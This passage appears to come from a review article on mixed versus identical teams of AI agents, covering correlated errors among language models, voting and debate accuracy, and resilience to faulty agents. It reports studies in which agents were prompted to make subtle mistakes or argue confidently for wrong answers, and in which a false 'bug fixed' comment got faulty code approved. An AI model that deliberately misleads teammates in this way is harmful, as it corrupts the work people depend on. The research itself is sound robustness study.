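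These experiments vary the training partners rather than the members of the deployed team, and they produce a single policy that can adapt to others. In *PopGen* (2026), for example, the trained agent collects the dish and serves the soup if its partner fetches onions, and fetches the onions if its partner takes the dish. This role inference, which sensor noise can disrupt, is the aim of the training. The results therefore support varied training for any team, but don't show that the members of a deployed team should have separate policies.

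More variety among partners also doesn't always help. *PopGen* found that a more diverse pool raised the average reward with partners not met in training, but the gains levelled off beyond four members. Two simpler methods, including training an agent with copies of itself, earned no reward with their worst partners in Overcooked. Hedayatian, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay of Training Population Diversity, Theory of Mind*, got the opposite result in the same game. A search method designed to find behaviours as different as possible produced the most diverse population they compared, yet agents trained with it coordinated worse with strangers. Several measures of diversity all predicted the trained agents' performance poorly.

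This may be because a search for diverse partners also produces some that behave as no real partner would, and agents learn little from practising with them. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026) varies its simulated partners only within limits on human perception and movement. Agents trained with these partners matched the strongest alternatives. They did no worse when the researchers changed the procedure that generates partners, whereas agents from two standard population methods did. The planned test with human players had not yet taken place, so it is still unknown whether training with humanlike partners better prepares agents to work with people.

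## Mixed and identical teams of language models

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can also work in teams by exchanging text. One agent might write a program while another tests it and reports the bugs. Each agent observes the messages it receives and acts by writing a reply. Unlike the simulated robots, these agents seldom learn together. A designer usually takes models that are already trained and gives each one a prompt, a written instruction describing its job.

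A team of language models can be diverse in its underlying models, roles or tools. Agents that run on different models, such as one from OpenAI and one from Google, are the closest equivalent of agents with separate policies. Agents that run on the same model but are prompted with different roles or personas are more like robots that share a policy and each receive an agent index, because only their input differs. Agents can also differ in their tools, for instance if only one of them can run code.

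A team member may give a wrong answer, either by mistake or because an attacker controls it. A message may pick up errors on its way to another member. Teammates may also accept an error and build on it, so that one agent's mistake spreads to the team's work.

### Different models, same mistakes

Mixing models protects a team only if the models make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong option when both answered a multiple-choice question wrongly. Among 71 models, on questions with three wrong options, they did so 60% of the time, against 33% expected by chance. Among 349 models, on questions that mostly had nine wrong options, the rate was 42%, against 13% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did pairs of accurate models, even when they came from different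 companies.

Faulty test questions explain a little of this agreement. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) reports 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 models got wrong. At least 36 models chose the same option on seven of these questions, and flaws in the test caused at least some of that agreement.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how often nine models from seven companies fail on the same question, whether or not they choose the same wrong option. Each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and judged whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 people counted as the correct answer. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. By the same arithmetic as for robots that average their estimates, the nine votes carried as much information as 2.2 independent ones, and adding more models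 with the same correlation could never raise that above about 2.6. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent.

A majority vote of the nine models was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model 71.8%. On two similar sets of questions, the best single model beat the vote by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which people disagree, so some of the shared "errors" are probably defensible readings. But the effective number of independent votes was also about two on a different task, choosing the better of two responses.

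Correlations between pairs of models can also understate how often a large group fails together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 maths problems to 67 models from 21 providers, and all of them failed on the same 17 problems (5.2%). A statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted only 2.3%. Some problems seem to be hard for all current models, and voting doesn't help when every model is wrong.

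Multiple-choice tests probably make mixed teams look safer than they would be in open-ended work, because with four options and dozens of models, at least one usually guesses right. Among 130 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, Chen found none that every model got wrong. When the models had to write their own answers, all of them failed on 10 of 79 questions.

Choosing models from different companies helps less than the lower correlation suggests. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, write the chance that two models both accept the same false claim as

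p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are the models' error rates on false claims and ρ is the correlation between their errors. Suppose each model accepts 15% of false claims. They would both accept the same one 2.3% of the time if their errors were independent, 6.8% with a correlation of 0.36, and 5.6% with a correlation of 0.26. Lowering each model's error rate to 10% would do more, bringing the figure to 4.2% even at the higher correlation.

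Gorbett and colleagues compared pairs of models from the same family with pairs from different families. They used 15 open models and mostly trained simple classifiers to read each model's judgement from its internal activations. With one type of classifier, the correlation was 0.36 for same-family pairs and 0.26 for different-family pairs, but the rate at which both models accepted a false claim fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the correlation also fell, but the rate rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

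### Accuracy when every agent works

Diversity could still help despite these overlaps, since the errors of two copies of one model overlap even more. The broadest test is *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (Yang, Qu and colleagues, 2026), which used three small open models (Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B) and seven sets of questions on maths, logic, medicine and common sense. Teams of 2 to 16 agents either voted or debated for four rounds. Yang, Qu and colleagues count tools as a source of diversity, but their four kinds of team differ only in models and personas (such as "expert mathematician" or "careful logician").

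| Team | Agents needed to match 16 identical ones (vote / debate) | Best accuracy at any size (vote / debate) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, no personas | 16 / 16 | 65.5% / 65.5% |
| Same model, different personas | 8 / 12 | 66.0% / 66.1% |
| Different models, no personas | 4 / 4 | 71.5% / 71.3% |
| Different models and personas | 2 / 2 | 76.9% / 77.4% |

Two fully diverse agents scored 67.7% when they voted, while sixteen identical agents scored 65.3%. Most of the gain from diversity came from mixing models. Personas added about half a point to single-model teams and more than five points to mixed-model teams.

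Yang, Qu and colleagues explain the result by the number of "effective channels", meaning sources of information that don't repeat each other. They estimate this by turning each agent's answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then calculating how many independent directions the answers span. The estimate is close to 1 if all the agents write nearly the same thing, and approaches the number of agents if their answers are unrelated. On one set of science questions, the estimate rose from 1.20 for identical voters to 1.52 for fully diverse ones, and accuracy rose from 81.3% to 87.5%. Like SND, this measure needs no answer key, and a team can score higher just by being wrong in more ways.

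The comparison favours the mixed teams, though. The score for identical teams is an average over three teams, each running on a different model. The mixed teams beat that average, but a designer who wanted identical agents would choose the best of the three models.

Chen formed all 455 possible trios from 15 models and compared each trio's majority vote with its best member. On average, the vote was 10 points less accurate than the best member on a hard set of questions and 2 points less accurate on an easier mix, since two weaker models can outvote a strong one. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 15 models voted on questions about Colombian law. The vote was again less accurate than the best single model, at 84.3% compared with 90.5%, even though at least one model had the right answer 98.4% of the time.

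Mixing did help when Chen chose models of similar quality. Three such models together beat three separate answers from the best single model by 2.7 points on average. The correlation between errors was 0.42 for the different models and 0.80 for repeated answers from the same one. A team of different but similarly good models therefore has an advantage, but it is small compared with what a poorly chosen team can lose.

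A designer can also give each model the work it does best. *X-MAS* (2025) scored 27 models on five functions that agents perform in such teams and used the scores to build mixed versions of four existing multi-agent systems. The mixed versions were more accurate. This supports using specialists, whether or not the models make different mistakes.

Evidence on roles alone is mixed, and the kind of role seems to matter. In *AGENTGROUPCHAT-V2*, Gu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) gave teams 100 hard maths problems, with Qwen2.5-72B playing every agent. When each agent had its own job, such as calculating or looking for errors, average accuracy rose from 32.5% to 53.5% as teams grew from two agents to five. When every agent was a "math expert", accuracy fell from 34.5% to 31.5% as teams grew.

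Muralidharan, Kwak and An (2025), in *Can Lessons From Human Teams Be Applied to Multi-Agent Systems?*, instead gave agents an age, gender, ethnicity and occupation. All agents in a team used the same model, one of four small ones, and answered questions about common sense, strategy, social situations and hate speech. These personas lowered accuracy by an average of 1.35 points in flat teams, where agents discuss as equals and then vote, and by 0.3 points in teams with a leader. Muralidharan and colleagues suggest that the personas caused conflict or misunderstanding. A simpler possibility is that telling a model it is a 60-year-old electrician gives it no new way to solve a problem, unlike telling it to check the arithmetic.

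None of these experiments includes a faulty agent or a corrupted message. They measure accuracy when every agent works normally, and a fair test of resilience has to compare teams that are equally accurate under those conditions.

### What discussion does to the differences

Agents that vote don't influence one another, but agents in a discussion read each other's answers and then revise their own. An agent may spot a mistake that a teammate missed in its own answer. It may also adopt a teammate's mistake, or abandon a good approach because its teammates took another one. If this leaves the team with several copies of one answer, it loses the benefit of having different models.

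Ann, Liu and Tan (2026), in *The Interaction Tax*, compared teams that ran on one model with a mixed team that combined Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They tested the teams on 11 optimisation problems, where a program scores each proposed solution. Every single-model team scored zero on at least one problem, but the mixed team never did.

Compared with having the same models work independently and keeping the best solution, debate raised the average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, by 0.012 for single-model teams and lowered it by 0.078 for mixed teams. When each agent instead revised the previous agent's solution, the average rose by 0.051 for single-model teams and fell by 0.024 for mixed teams. Agents' solutions became more alike after they read each other's work, with the average distance between solutions falling from 0.315 to 0.229. Mixed teams had more to lose, since the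 best of three different solutions is already hard to improve on.

The loss was avoided in one arrangement, where the agents wrote their proposals without seeing each other's and one model then combined them. This raised the average for mixed teams by 0.016. However, the final model usually copied a proposal instead of combining several, and on five of seven problems it reproduced the best one at least 80% of the time.

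Debate helped mixed teams when faults in a solution were easy to find, but not when they were hard to find. In the Knapsack problem, agents choose the most valuable items that fit within a weight limit. An agent can tell that a solution is too heavy by adding up the weights, and then swap something out. Debate produced a valid solution in all ten runs with mixed models, but in only two of ten with a single model. In the 3AP-Free problem, agents build a large set of whole numbers in which no three are evenly spaced, as 2, 5 and 8 are. Finding three evenly spaced numbers means searching through many combinations. Single-model debates produced a valid solution in six of ten runs, and mixed ones in none. Ten runs are few, but chance would produce a gap this large only about 1% of the time.

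Other results in the study are less certain. In a separate experiment on three problems, using different models raised the score by 0.188, but almost all of this gain came from one problem on which GPT-4o gave the same good answer every time. Without that problem, the gain was 0.014. Averaged over all the problems, no team arrangement beat the best single-agent method.

### Teams with a faulty agent

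In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) put one faulty agent into each of six existing systems and tested the systems on coding, maths, translation and text evaluation. They made the agent faulty either by rewriting its prompt so that it made subtle mistakes, or by having a language model insert errors into a fifth of the lines or sentences in its messages.

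With one faulty agent, systems in which agents pass work along a chain lost an average of 23.7 points out of 100, compared with 10.5 for systems in which agents talk as equals and 5.5 for systems with a lead agent. Huang and colleagues attribute the smallest loss to the lead agent, which can compare several answers to the same question. The faulty agent's job probably mattered as well. In the chains, it was the only agent that wrote the code, so it had no backup, whereas in one of the systems with a lead agent it was one of two debaters.

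The tests also show how an error spreads. In one example, an agent wrote faulty code and its teammate noticed the bug. When the same code included a comment saying the bug had already been fixed, the teammate approved it. False comments like this worked on all six systems.

Huang and colleagues then told every agent to challenge the messages it received and added an inspector, an extra agent that checks and corrects each message. In a three-agent coding chain, the faulty agent had cut the score from 76.2 to 43.3, and these two measures brought it back to 75.0. Each system ran on a single model, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o, so agents that share a model can catch many of each other's errors, but they need to be told to look for them.

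The results also suggest that identical agents can be too similar. Some debates between copies of one model became repetitive, and inserting an obvious error ended the repetition and improved the final score by up to 12%. But Huang and colleagues did not compare these teams with mixed ones.

Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues (2026) compared mixed and identical teams of language models in *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers*. Three agents answered a question separately, then revised their answers over several rounds while reading each other's. A faulty agent had instructions to argue confidently for a wrong answer. For questions that every working agent had answered correctly at the start, the researchers counted how often at least one of those agents had switched to a wrong answer by the end.

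| Team | Llama-3.1-70B, hard maths | GPT-4.1, hard maths | GPT-4.1, science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three copies, none faulty | 13.6% | 8.7% | 0.4% |
| Two working copies and a faulty one | 30.8% | 9.1% | 7.3% |
| One working copy, a faulty copy and a working gpt-oss-120b | 6.1% | 5.4% | 2.6% |

In all three settings, replacing one of the working copies with a different model, gpt-oss-120b, made the team harder to mislead. With Llama, the mixed team with a faulty member lost fewer correct answers than the identical team did without one.

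Part of this improvement may come from counting the new model as one of the two working agents, rather than from the agents helping each other. If gpt-oss-120b never gave up a correct answer, the rate could fall by as much as half even if the remaining copy were as easily misled as before. That is enough to explain the fall from 9.1% to 5.4% with GPT-4.1 on maths. The fall from 30.8% to 6.1% with Llama is too large to explain this way alone, so the remaining copy probably did benefit from its new teammate.

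The mixed team's advantage may also come from gpt-oss-120b being better at these problems. With no faulty agent, swapping it in for one of three Llama agents raised final accuracy on hard maths from 42% to 71%, so the two teams differed in normal performance as well as in diversity. A fairer test would include a team of three gpt-oss-120b agents, one of them faulty. If that team held up as well as the mixed one, the advantage would come from the stronger model.

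Adding a different model also carries a risk. When the gpt-oss-120b agent was the faulty one and the two Llama agents worked normally, final accuracy fell to 22%. If the added model has a probability q of being faulty, the expected accuracy is 71 − 49q percent, which is better than the 42% of three Llama agents as long as q is below 59%. Nilayam and colleagues' own formula puts the break-even probability at 98%, but it uses the share of changed answers that were harmful changes, which was already 89% in the identical team and could hardly rise. Final accuracy is therefore the better guide here.

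*Securing Multi-Agent Systems by Design* (2026) reports a similar result for systems in which a manager agent combines the work of groups of agents. When one agent was malicious, drawing the agents from a larger pool of underlying models made the system more secure. When each group had only one agent, the malicious agent became a single point of failure because the manager used its response directly.

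### Recovering from a wrong answer

In these tests the faulty agent stays in the team throughout, so they measure robustness. *Beyond Division of Labor* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to studying resilience in the strict sense, because it tests whether a team that has given a wrong answer goes on to find the right one. Each team had a planner, an executor that carried out the plan, and a reviewer, all played by the same model. When the reviewer approved an answer, the team submitted it to an evaluator that had the solution. If the answer was wrong, the evaluator sent back a hint and the team could try again, with a limit of six rounds.

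When the researchers removed the roles and gave all three agents the same short prompt, the division of labour largely disappeared. On competition maths with gemma-4, all three agents wrote their own final answer in 97% of first rounds, which had never happened with roles. The first answer was right equally often in both kinds of team. But the team without roles recovered from 61% of its wrong first answers, compared with 22% for the team with roles, so its final accuracy was higher, at 92.1% compared with 84.6%. The team without roles also recovered more often with the two other models and on science questions.

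The cause seems to be the reviewer's caution, which reduced how often the team learned that it was wrong. Teams with roles submitted 1.3 answers per failed problem, compared with 3.2 for teams without roles, so they received fewer hints. When the researchers kept the role prompts but submitted an answer after every round, whatever the reviewer decided, recovery rose from 20% to 61% on 400 problems.

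Few real teams have an evaluator that knows the answer, and frequent attempts would be a greater drawback if each evaluation were expensive or unreliable. Yang, Li and colleagues also ran the team without roles and withheld the evaluator's verdicts and hints. The three copies of gemma-4 then recovered from only 5% of their wrong first answers. On 84.5% of the problems they failed, they submitted the same wrong answer every time.
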